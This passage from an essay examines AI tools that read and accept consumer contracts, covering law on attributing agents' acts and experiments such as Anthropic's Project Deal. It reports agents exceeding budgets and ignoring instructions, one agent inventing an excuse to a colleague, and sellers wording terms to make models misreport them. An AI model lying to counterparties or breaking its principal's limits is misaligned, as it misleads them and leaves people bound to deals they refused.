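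Twenty people are too few to reveal a modest benefit, and some of them spent part of their ten minutes comparing the summaries with the original. Still, the amount of relevant text probably explains much of the result. TermSight divided the social media terms into 759 passages and marked 172 of them as relevant to the reader. The summaries of those 172 passages, at up to 12 words each, could total about 2,000 words. A tool that showed only the three most surprising terms would be easier to absorb, but it would have to choose them well.

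*Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* (2026) reports a more encouraging experiment. Participants stated their privacy preferences, then decided whether to accept various services' policies, with or without an AI tool that read them. Those with the tool understood the main data practices significantly better and were more likely to refuse practices that conflicted with their preferences. This tests consent better than a quiz alone because it compares people's choices with the preferences they had stated. However, the tool's developers ran the experiment, so an independent replication would be useful. In a smaller study of 22 users' reactions, Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025) found that an AI tool made people more aware of what privacy policies contained, though they had trouble deciding how far to trust it.

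People may also understand a term and still fail to act in time. Huang and Xiao (2026, *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*) simulated a car rental market in which language models played the customers, their assistants and the sellers. Each contract included a pre-ticked extra that customers could cancel online before a deadline. Without an assistant, the simulated renters read the terms on 82.5 percent of days but cancelled in time on only 36 percent of rentals. With an assistant that summarised the terms, recommended a plan and set reminders, the cancellation rate rose to 93 percent. Letting the assistant cancel the extra itself raised the rate only to 97 percent.

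Real people read far less than these simulated ones, so the percentages don't carry over. But the gap between reading and cancelling suggests that an AI reader should give people a date and something to do, as well as an explanation. A total price, for example, is much easier to act on than a summary of an arbitration clause, and there is field evidence that showing it helps. Huang and Xiao cite a randomised experiment by Lu and colleagues (2025) in which a shopping tool showed customers the full price, including fees that sellers usually add late in the checkout. The tool eliminated most of the resulting overcharge for the people who used it.

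### How a summary can mislead

People have few ways to spot a bad summary without reading the contract. Six of the TermSight participants compared the first few summaries with the original text, decided they were good, and relied on later ones. Checking a sample is sensible, but it would not have worked well with the models that Marotta-Wurgler and Stein tested, because a correct answer to one question was weak evidence that the next would be correct.

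Clear writing may add to the problem. Decades of research show that people trust what they find easy to understand, according to *Do you trust me now?* (Terry College of Business). *Plain English in User Terms* (Dagogo-Jack and Samples, 2025) describes five studies of how this trust extends to platforms that put plain-language captions beside their legal terms. A company could therefore benefit from a friendly summary even if the terms themselves were harsh.

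The slant of a summary matters too. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), about 2,000 people saw mock search results on debated health topics, and most also saw an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. The summaries shifted people's attitudes and intentions. If contract summaries work the same way, people would make different decisions about the same clause depending on whether the summary said "you can settle disputes quickly without going to court" or "you give up your right to sue".

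A summary can also describe the contract accurately but mislead customers about the law. In Britain, a company can't exclude its liability to consumers for injuries caused by its own negligence, but it might put such a clause in its terms anyway. Most customers would never read the clause, but an AI summary that says "you can't claim if you are hurt" could discourage them from making valid claims. Arbel and Becher warn of this. A fairly clear remedy is for the tool to check each clause against local law and mark the ones that a court would probably not enforce.

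Companies may also word terms so that AI tools misreport them. Arbel and Becher describe subtle changes in wording that exploit the statistical way language models process text without changing a clause's legal meaning. They think the law is poorly prepared to detect or deter this. Because many customers would use the same few models, wording that worked on one model could mislead all its users at once.

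When a third-party tool makes a mistake, the customer usually bears the loss. The seller knows only that the customer clicked to accept, and will hold the customer to the original terms. Air Canada had to pay because the chatbot was its own, but a travel company has no such responsibility for a tool that the traveller chose. Suing the tool's provider may not help either. Most people who use an AI reader have presumably not read the provider's own terms. Equitable Growth's *Terms and conditions for generative AI users outline a new legal framework* (2026) explains that AI companies use such terms to limit liability and set the rules for disputes.

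### How many AI readers would discipline sellers?

AI readers could help even people who don't use them, by enlarging the informed minority that sellers have to please. Under the earlier condition, r·m > (1 − r)·g, a one-sided term becomes unprofitable when the share of customers who leave over it, r, exceeds g/(m + g), where m is the margin lost on each customer who leaves and g is the gain from each who stays. For the holiday seller with a $150 margin, a data-sharing term worth $5 per customer becomes unprofitable once 3.2 percent of customers leave over it. For a term worth $30, the threshold is 16.7 percent. Both figures are far above the one or two in a thousand who open software licences, but AI readers might seem to make them achievable.

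However, an AI reader deters a term only if enough of the customers it warns leave. Suppose the tool catches the term 90 percent of the time and one in ten of the customers it warns goes elsewhere. Then only 9 percent of the tool's users count towards r, and about 36 percent of all customers would need an AI reader to deter the $5 term. The $30 term would survive even if every customer had one, because r would reach only 9 percent, which deters only terms worth less than about $15. One in ten may also be too high, since only about 5 percent of the students on the music site declined its terms.

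The calculation still assumes that the seller can't tell readers from non-readers. AI readers could make the two easier to tell apart, because software may fetch the terms page in a recognisable way. The seller could then keep its harsh terms for everyone without an AI reader, no matter how many other people have one. Arbel and Becher foresee this and suggest that laws against unfair and deceptive practices could stop it.

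In Huang and Xiao's simulation, sellers couldn't see which renters had assistants. When half the renters got an assistant that could cancel the extra, sellers cut their fees and raised the daily rate by about $4.40. Renters with assistants still saved $8.70 a day, and those who never had one paid about 40 cents more, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. When programs that followed fixed pricing rules replaced the language models, people without assistants paid $3.60 a day more. Whether AI readers help or hurt the people without them depends on how sellers respond. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems choose purchases, sellers will pick the prices and descriptions those systems respond to.

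AI readers also have much less effect when every seller uses the same term. If all travel companies require arbitration, a traveller who learns about the clause cannot switch to a company without it, and r shrinks to the few who would rather stay at home. An AI reader that ranked contracts could change this by making a company with a better term easy to find. A company that dropped a $5 term would give up $5 on each existing customer and earn $150 on each new one, so it would need only one new customer for every 30 it already had to break even. According to a Jotwell review, Arbel and Becher expect some competition over terms even if AI readers are not widely adopted. However, rivals could quickly copy the better term. That would be good for customers, but a company that expected to be copied would have less reason to go first.

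### Could AI readers expand the duty to read?

Courts might respond to AI readers by protecting customers less. A company could argue that anyone with a phone now has an excellent opportunity to understand the terms as well as read them. *Read But Not Understood?* distinguishes people who don't try to read a contract from people who couldn't have understood it anyway. Holding the first group to the contract is at least coherent, because not reading may be a rational choice, but this reasoning doesn't cover the second group. The distinction could help the company, because if an AI reader can explain any contract, a court might treat every customer who didn't understand as someone who chose not to.

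The argument could also apply to other rules. A company accused of hiding an unconscionable clause in small print could reply that an AI reader would have found it. Arbel and Becher see AI readers as a challenge to protections that assume customers don't read, such as those in the Restatement of Consumer Contracts. They urge policymakers not to expand the duty to read too soon. In Europe, a court might start to assume that the attentive average consumer uses a chatbot.

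They are right to be cautious about a stricter duty to read. Almost no software shoppers opened the licence, although they could have, so it would be rash to assume that people will use an AI reader just because one exists. A stricter duty would also hold customers responsible for the tool's mistakes, including any that the seller induced.

In *The Duty to Read the Unreadable*, Benoliel and Becher (2019) observe that courts expect consumers to read their contracts, but that companies have no general duty to make them readable. AI weakens the case for this arrangement, because a company can run its draft through several AI readers, see which clauses they get wrong and rewrite them. Doing this once is surely cheaper than having a million customers check the same contract separately. Huang and colleagues, whose readers struggled even with help, suggest replacing long terms of service with shorter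 contracts for particular situations.

A court could still consider what a particular customer did. Suppose a traveller asked an AI reader about the arbitration clause, got an accurate answer, and booked anyway when a similar holiday without the clause was available. That would be much better evidence of consent than a click. But the evidence would be in the traveller's private chat history, and if companies could demand such records in court, customers would have a reason not to ask an AI about the terms.

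## Is a person bound by terms that their AI agent accepted?

An AI agent, unlike an AI reader, can accept terms on a customer's behalf, and the customer will usually be bound by them. Much of the relevant law dates from the 1990s, when companies already used software to reorder stock without anyone checking, and lawmakers wanted those orders to count as contracts. The law is less clear when an agent disobeys an instruction or malfunctions. A customer can also be bound by a clause without having meaningfully consented to it.

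### A tool or an agent

Lawyers reach this result in two ways. One is to treat the software as a tool. If a shop owner types an order and sends it by fax, the order is the owner's. On this view, the traveller's AI agent is just a more complicated machine for sending orders, so whatever it clicks counts as the traveller's own click.

The other route borrows from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, such as a company's buyers. A human agent can bind a principal in two main ways:

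- With actual authority, the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act done. This covers the ordinary steps of a job as well as explicit instructions.
- With apparent authority, the seller reasonably believes that the agent may act, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. A company that gives someone the title "head of purchasing" can't escape a contract because it had privately told them to spend no more than $10,000.

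These rules don't fit AI agents well. The commentary to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of American law, says a computer program can't legally be an agent because it is not a person. It treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when the program malfunctions. Actual authority also depends on what the agent reasonably believed, and that test is hard to apply to software. A seller can sue a human agent who had no authority, but not a language model. If the traveller isn't bound, the seller bears the loss unless it has a claim against the agent's provider.

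Agency law and the tool view usually give the same result. They can differ when an agent disobeys its instructions, because what the principal authorised matters only under agency law. A court could still apply the tests of authority by analogy, without treating the software as a person. Those tests suit a system that chooses between products better than a comparison with a fax machine does.

### The American statutes

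The main American text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted in some form. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person's review. Section 14 then sets out three rules:

- Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the resulting terms.
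- An electronic agent and an individual can form a contract, for example when a person clicks a button knowing that this will complete a purchase.
- Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

According to the official comments, the intention a contract requires comes from programming and using the machine. The drafters had simple programs in mind, but they foresaw software that might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and let courts interpret the definition accordingly.

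Section 14 establishes that there can be a contract, and section 9 covers whose contract it is. An electronic record is attributed to a person if it was "the act of the person". Under the comments, this includes acts of the person's electronic agent, which they call a tool. So if the traveller's AI agent books through a travel company's automated checkout, the lack of human review is no defence.

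Section 10 lets people undo some errors. Suppose a customer orders 11 tickets instead of one from an airline's automated site, and the site gives no chance to catch the mistake. The customer can cancel the order by promptly telling the airline about it, following reasonable instructions for returning the tickets, and not using them. The airline's terms can't remove this right.

The rule probably won't help the traveller, though, because it covers an error "made by the individual" in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, and here the traveller's own software made the error. The comments confine the rule to human error, although it seems fair that if the software's click counts as the traveller's, its mistakes should too. Many checkouts also let the customer correct the order on a confirmation screen, which defeats the claim even if an AI agent clicked straight through that screen.

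The ordinary law of mistake governs cases that section 10 doesn't cover. American courts rarely release a party from a contract because of a mistake that only that party made. The main exceptions are when the other party caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, and when enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract can't be denied legal effect solely because electronic agents helped to make it, as long as their actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't define when an agent's actions are attributable to a person, which leaves that question to other law.

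### The United Nations model law

The UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and later published it with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. Like the American rules, Article 5 bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed it.

Article 7 sets out how to attribute an automated system's output to a person. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for this, that procedure applies. Otherwise the output is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and this does not change merely because the output was unexpected. The guide firmly endorses the tool view, and avoids calling systems "autonomous" or their outputs "decisions" so as not to suggest that the systems have a will of their own.

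It can be hard to tell who the user is when one company builds a system, another runs it and a customer gives it instructions. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, the purpose of the contract, and customary practice. In the holiday booking, the provider runs the servers, but the traveller asked for the trip and will go on it, so the traveller is almost certainly the user. Not knowing what the agent was doing at each step doesn't change the traveller's position.

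Countries can also choose to enact Article 8, which deals with unexpected actions. It stops the seller from relying on something the traveller's agent did if two conditions are met:

- The traveller could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The seller knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the traveller did not expect it.

The article can defeat a whole contract or a single term. The drafters considered it useful for some countries but unnecessary for others, where the existing law of mistake already covers many of the same cases.

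Article 8's opening words, "Unless otherwise agreed by the parties", are a serious weakness for consumers. A travel company could add a clause stating that customers accept everything their AI agents do, and the traveller's agent would accept it along with the other terms. The model law leaves consumer protection law in place, so a European court might strike out the clause as unfair. American customers would have to rely mostly on unconscionability. The first condition may also become harder to meet as people learn that AI agents sometimes ignore instructions, because a seller can then more easily argue that the traveller should have expected the agent to do so.

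### A European exception for consumers

The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts model rules, began from a similar position. Its *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (2022) attribute an automated decision to the system's operator. Its 2025 Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts add an exception. According to its *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 22 limits how far an assistant's actions count as the consumer's when the assistant deviates from reasonable expectations. The limit is intended for cases of malfunction and overreach.

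This appears more generous to consumers than Article 8 of the UN model law, because the institute bases the limit on how the assistant behaved, not on what the seller knew. At the same event, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, worried that this would be unfair to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. She also doubted that the institute had moved away from agency law, since its "tools" have several agent-like features. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission liked the certainty the rules offer but thought some might go too far and hold back innovation.

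Article 6 tries to prevent this problem by requiring suppliers to let consumers confirm a contract or object to it, or opt out entirely. The Model Rules are proposals, not law. Two of their drafters have since been working on terms that companies could use with each other. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is the seventh version of those terms, produced in May 2026, which the institute had yet to approve.

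### The holiday, clause by clause

Suppose the trip costs $2,900 and the traveller's only instruction was to stay under $3,000. Under all of these regimes, the traveller would be bound by the booking and the price. They would almost certainly be bound by the non-refundable fare too, because accepting such a common condition is an ordinary part of booking a trip.

It is harder to say whether the arbitration clause binds the customer. Under Section 14 of the American statute, the court applies ordinary contract law, which requires the page to give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms. That test is meant for a person looking at a screen, but software that reads the page's code can find a pale grey link as easily as a bright red one. Under agency law, what an agent learns while doing its job generally counts as known to its principal, so a seller could argue that a customer with an AI agent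 has notice of the terms however faint the link is. Courts should resist this argument, because it would let sellers hide terms from people and then rely on software having found them. They could instead ask whether a human customer would have noticed the terms on the same page.

The traveller could also argue that permission to book a trip doesn't include permission to give up the right to sue. American courts have heard similar arguments in nursing home cases, where a relative signs an arbitration agreement along with the admission papers. Kentucky's highest court held that a representative needed explicit authority to give up someone's access to the courts. In *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* (2017), the US Supreme Court rejected that rule because it singled out arbitration. A state can still apply its general rules about authority, but a law requiring AI agents to have special permission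 to accept arbitration would probably fail for the same reason.

The traveller's instruction supports the data-sharing clause least. A holiday company needs a passport number to book a flight, but it doesn't need to pass personal data to advertisers. An agency lawyer would therefore doubt that the agent had actual authority to agree to the clause. The company could answer that the traveller gave the agent their account and card details, which made the agent look authorised to accept whatever the checkout required. Article 8 offers the traveller little help, since such clauses are common enough to expect. Where the GDPR applies, the company must still meet that law's separate standard for consent, even if the agent's click counts as the traveller's.

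Suppose instead that the traveller says "under $3,000, and no non-refundable fares", but the agent books a non-refundable fare for $2,900. The traveller then falls ill and wants the money back. Under the tool view, the instruction is private and changes nothing. Under agency law, the agent had no actual authority, so the seller has to show apparent authority. It could point to the stored card, or to earlier bookings by the same agent that the traveller had paid for without complaint. The second condition of Article 8 is not met if the seller did not know about the instruction. Only the European exception is likely to release the traveller.

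The result changes if the agent told the seller about the restriction, for instance by searching its site for refundable trips only. The seller then had reason to know that the traveller didn't want this fare, so it couldn't reasonably believe that the agent had authority to accept the fare. The traveller would also have a much stronger case under both Article 8 and the law of mistake.

Finally, suppose a fault makes the agent repeat the booking until the traveller has 12 identical trips for the same dates, at a total of $34,800. The traveller should escape 11 of the bookings under any of these rules, because the seller could tell from its own records that the duplicates were a mistake. If the fault had instead made the agent book one trip in the wrong month, the traveller would find it harder to escape the booking, because the seller would have had no way to notice the mistake.

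The table summarises the likely results. It assumes that the country has enacted Article 8 and that the European rules have become law.

| | Tool view in US statutes | Agency law by analogy | UN model law | European Model Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget only, non-refundable fare | Bound | Bound | Bound | Probably bound |
| Ban on such fares, seller unaware | Bound | Depends on apparent authority | Bound | Probably not bound |
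| Ban on such fares, seller told | Probably can escape the fare rule | Not bound unless the traveller later approves | Probably can escape the fare rule | Probably not bound |
| Twelve identical bookings | Probably bound by one | Probably bound by one | Probably bound by one | Probably bound by one |

The regimes differ only over the private ban, where someone has to bear the loss even though neither the traveller nor the seller did anything wrong. One reason for the traveller to pay is that they chose the agent. But the seller could add a question at checkout asking agents whether their users had ruled anything out, which would cost almost nothing. The provider may be the best party to pay, since it built the system that ignored the instruction. UNCITRAL deliberately left the traveller's claim against the provider to other law, so the provider's terms may determine how much the traveller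 can recover.

### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade

Most of these results depend partly on what the seller knew, but the seller may also be using software, and its staff may never have seen the booking. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020).

In April 2017, a fault cut the software of Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, off from outside market prices, and most of the offers on the exchange disappeared. Quoine's system then began closing out some customers' positions by buying ether at whatever price was available. Another customer, B2C2, had a trading program that was offering ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the going rate. B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set that price as a fallback for when the program lacked market data. The two programs traded without anyone approving the trades. Quoine reversed them the next day,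 and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 must have known. Programs don't know things in the sense that contract law requires, so the majority looked at what Boonen knew, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he had realised that only a mistaken buyer would accept such a price, and had meant to exploit that. It found that he had not, so Quoine had broken its contract by reversing the trades.

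Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's approach suits a program like B2C2's, which always gives the same output for the same input, so a court can learn a good deal about what it does from what its programmer was thinking. A language model's behaviour doesn't come from one programmer. One company trained it, another deploys it and writes some instructions, and neither may have considered the situation that led to the dispute. UNCITRAL's drafters discussed a rule for inferring a person's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the person put it to use, but they dropped the rule and left the question to judges.

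The difference between the two approaches could matter a lot for the 12 holiday bookings. If courts ask only what the people who set up the checkout had in mind, a travel company is best off when its staff never think about duplicate orders. Mance's approach gives the company a reason to catch duplicates. Article 8 is closer to his approach because it also covers what the seller could reasonably be expected to have known.

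If the traveller's agent tells the seller's chatbot "refundable fares only" and no employee reads the message, a court should still treat the company as knowing what it said. The company chose to receive customers' messages through a chatbot, and it would have known if a clerk had answered instead.

### Does the user's permission let an agent into a website?

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity tests whether a customer can send an AI agent to a seller's site when the seller doesn't want it there. Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon complained that the assistant did this without identifying itself as an AI agent and in violation of Amazon's terms of service. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse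 Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

On 9 March 2026 a trial court ordered Perplexity to stop, holding that it needed Amazon's permission regardless of what Amazon's customers had allowed. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the appeals court, on the facts before it, saw the user rather than the AI tool as the one who "accesses" Amazon.

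The court based this on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to go next. The court reasoned that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it needs the user's direction as well as Perplexity's instructions (passage reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). An agent that ran on a provider's computers and shopped for weeks on one general instruction would be a harder case.

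So a user's permission was enough, at this stage, to keep Perplexity from probable liability under the hacking laws, but the ruling doesn't give customers a general right to send agents wherever they like. According to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*, the court limited its ruling to the factual record before it. The ruling concerned a temporary order, so it did not end the lawsuit. Amazon told Engadget that it disagreed with the decision, remained confident in its case and was considering its next steps (*Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*).

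The ruling supports the tool view, although it concerns access to computers, not contracts. The tool view may not always favor users, because if the agent's visit counts as the user's own, the user is in breach when that visit breaks the site's terms, and the site may close the user's account.

### What the contract contains when nobody read it

The written text normally decides what the terms are, even if neither side read it. But sometimes it doesn't cover what happened. The traveller's hotel might close for repairs a week before the trip, under a contract that mentions storms and strikes but not repairs. Courts fill such gaps partly by asking what the parties would have agreed to. Emails may offer some clues if people negotiated the deal, but if two AI agents made it in seconds, the rest of the document may be nearly all the evidence.

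Arbel and Hoffman, in *Generative Gap Filling*, tested how much that evidence can reveal. They hid one term in each of three real contracts, which covered a rapper's tour date, an injured worker's legal fees and a supply of plastic bottles. They then described a dispute that the hidden term would settle and asked people and language models to choose the right outcome from four options. In the bottle dispute, for example, a tea company forecast needing 110,000 extra bottles and then refused to take them. The hidden term let the manufacturer charge for bottles it had made because of a forecast.

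Guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time. The 465 ordinary people averaged 55 percent, the 48 lawyers and judges 59 percent, and the six leading models 88 percent. On a stricter measure, which also required getting a detail of the hidden term right, the models scored 54 percent and people about 26 percent. None of the 84 model runs that correctly held the tea company liable also picked the right price.

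The models relied heavily on what such contracts usually say. With the contract removed and only its title left, they still scored 68 percent. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that general expectations about deals explain about two-thirds of the models' success and the particular text explains the rest. In a further test on 119 recent commercial contracts, the models were right 94 percent of the time when the hidden term matched the usual market or legal rule, but only 60 percent when it departed from it. (A model sorted the terms into those two groups, so the split is approximate.)

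Commercial parties had negotiated these terms, whereas the seller wrote every word of the holiday contract. A model that predicts the missing term from that contract would mostly predict what the seller would have written. If the other clauses favour the company, the model might well predict a voucher for the closed hotel instead of a refund. That prediction would fit the rest of the contract, but it would poorly describe anything the traveller agreed to.

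Arbel and Hoffman recognise that it is odd to ask what the parties would have bargained for when nobody bargained or read anything. But they argue that asking what consumers reasonably expect may be no better. Finding out takes expensive surveys, and people who are used to harsh contracts expect harsh terms. Using a model to predict what the parties would have bargained for costs little, and a customer can challenge the prediction by running another model.

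This is a fair criticism of surveys, but the prediction's low cost doesn't make it evidence of consent. A legal default, such as a refund when the hotel closes, would cost just as little and wouldn't depend on how one-sided the rest of the contract is. Arbel and Hoffman also propose "choice of model" clauses, in which the parties name the AI system that will help fill gaps in the contract. Two companies might negotiate such a clause, but in a consumer contract the seller would choose the model and the traveller's agent would accept it along with the other terms.

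### Being bound without having consented

Rules of attribution settle who bears the risk of what an automated system does. Under UNCITRAL's model law, a court doesn't need to know what the user was thinking or whether the user knew what the system did. There are still good reasons to hold the traveller to the booking, since the traveller set the agent to work and stood to benefit, and the seller kept a room free. But these reasons would be just as good if the traveller had never thought about the terms, so they can't show that the traveller consented to them.

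When the traveller gives the agent only a budget, the terms that bind them without their consent are mainly those on arbitration and data sharing, which they never considered. The gap between being bound and having consented is widest when the traveller banned non-refundable fares and the law enforces one anyway, because the traveller had considered that term and refused it.

A person can also consent after the agent has acted. Under agency law, a principal can ratify a deal that an agent had no authority to make, either by approving it or by keeping its benefits. Ratification generally requires knowledge of the important facts, and it covers the whole deal, so the traveller can't keep the cheap price and reject the fare rule. Suppose the agent reports that it could find only a non-refundable trip, that it has booked one against instructions, and that the traveller has until tomorrow to cancel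 for free. A traveller who reads this and keeps the trip has agreed to the fare rule far more clearly than most people who click "accept" themselves. A confirmation email that sits unread in the spam folder would not have the same effect.

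## How well do AI agents bargain for people, and can people tell?

The law will usually hold people to what their AI agents accept, so it matters how well the agents bargain. Most experiments have measured this with prices, because a price is easy to score. Suppose a seller would take any amount over $40 for a table and a buyer would pay up to $60. Any price in between leaves both better off and determines how they split the $20 difference. The buyer's agent can fail by not reaching a deal, by paying more than $60, or by paying $59 when the seller would have taken $45. A buyer who sees only the final price can tell when the agent has paid more than $60, but $59 looks like a success because the buyer doesn't know the seller would have taken less.

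### Project Deal

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its Claude models buy and sell its employees' belongings, an experiment described in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco took part. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent and gave everyone a $100 budget. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack, the company's messaging system. They wrote in ordinary language and never checked back with the people they acted for. (Anthropic adds that it doesn't think companies should deploy agents this way outside an experiment.)

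Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50 percent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the Opus-only markets was real, and afterwards people met to hand over what their agents had sold. Participants learned which market was real only after completing a survey. In the real market, agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total.

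The random assignment makes it possible to estimate the effect of using a better model. One employee's Opus agent asked $75 for her broken folding bike and settled at $65. When Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer, it got $38. The table shows the estimated effects across all participants. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

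| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with each deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The average price was about $20, so having the weaker model cost people roughly an eighth of the price, whether they were buying or selling. The estimated price differences may be a little too high. Anthropic randomised which model each person got, but the agents chose which deals to pursue, so Opus may have found keener buyers rather than bargained better, though that would still help the seller.

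### Did people notice?

After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants also ranked the four markets by what their agents had bought and sold for them. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one of the mixed markets and Opus in the other. Of these, 17 preferred their result with Opus and 11 their result with Haiku.

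Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The rankings are weak evidence for this because only 28 people gave them. They split 17 to 11, and a split at least that uneven would come up about a third of the time if everyone had tossed a coin. But only a split of 20 to 8 or wider would have been clear evidence that people could tell, and even if each person had a two-in-three chance of picking the Opus result, the split would fall short of that more often than not. The fairness ratings are more convincing because they are almost identical.

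Anthropic showed participants the results of all four markets before asking for their opinions, so the bike's owner could have compared $65 with $38. Outside an experiment, she would have seen only one of those prices, and $38 sounds reasonable for a broken bike.

Some people may have noticed the difference and not cared, because the sums were small. The agents also bought different things in each market, and someone might prefer the lamp that Haiku found to the few extra dollars that Opus earned.

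The sample limits what the experiment can show about other people. The participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which made the models, and only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. They traded with colleagues, which gave some of them a reason to be generous. One asked for an agent that would come across as "nice and not a haggler". No one traded with a business that had spent months tuning its own agent. Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot and has a commercial interest in the finding that its more expensive model gets better deals. The price gap is still plausible because other researchers have found similar gaps between larger and smaller models.

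### What an agent learns in five minutes

One Project Deal agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had judged his taste correctly but didn't know he had the board. Another agent, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, falsely said it had been slow to reply because it was moving into a new home. That did no harm, but if an agent invented a fact about something it was selling, the buyer might hold its principal responsible, much as a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot.

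Anthropic's next experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), measured how much an agent knows about the person it acts for. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away. 201 people took part, according to Colliander (2026) in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article in the Swedish business publication Realtid. Each person chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and an agent then swapped books for them on a trading floor. Participants also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could compare their ranking with their agent's.

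For each pair of the ten books, the agent was right if it preferred the same book as its person. The agents were right on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which is fair, since people's rankings of books they haven't read are probably unstable too. But an agent with this accuracy would still choose the wrong one of two books almost 40 percent of the time.

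Once trading began, the agents traded well. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because of what the agents didn't know about the people they represented. Better bargaining can't fix this, because an agent that misunderstands what a person wants would still get the wrong book, even if it got better terms. A longer interview would help, but it would take up time the agent was supposed to save. Economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for AI agents to depend partly on how users weigh the quality of decisions against the effort they save.

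An agent will find it harder to predict people's preferences about contract terms than about books. Most people know what they like to read, but few have a view on arbitration until something goes wrong, and a short chat about beaches and flight times is unlikely to bring it up. The agent would have to predict what the person it represents would think about a question they have never considered.

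### Broken budgets

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested language models by having them haggle over the prices of real products, from electronics to cars and houses. Both agents received the retail price. The seller's agent also received the estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent received its budget. Each of nine models acted as both buyer and seller against all the others. Five models came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3), two from DeepSeek and two from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family.

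Some buyers' agents accepted prices above their budget, despite instructions to reject such offers. Some offered more than the retail price, which a shopper could have paid without haggling. Some sellers' agents sold below cost, and some pairs kept bargaining without making progress or reaching a deal.

The size of the budget affected the bargaining even when agents stayed within it. Buyers' agents with large budgets gave in sooner, even though they were told to get the lowest possible price. With smaller budgets, they won significantly larger discounts on the same products. In the holiday example, the traveller means "under $3,000" as a limit, but an agent like these might treat $3,000 as an acceptable price. A traveller who names a generous figure to be safe could then pay more than one who says $2,500.

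Zhu and colleagues also found that the seller's choice of model affected the average discount from the retail price more than the buyer's did. When GPT-3.5 was selling, replacing the buyer's model changed the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was buying, replacing the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points. If the same holds in real shops, a customer who pays for a better agent can recover only part of what the shop gains from having one.

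### Do newer models still fail?

GPT-3.5 was the weakest negotiator in that study, and hardly anyone would choose it now. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better models bargain more rationally, using six models available in late 2025. It reused the games designed for *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi and colleagues, 2024). In the 2024 study, GPT-4 was the best negotiator overall, and a model could substantially raise its win rate by pretending to be desperate or acting aggressively.

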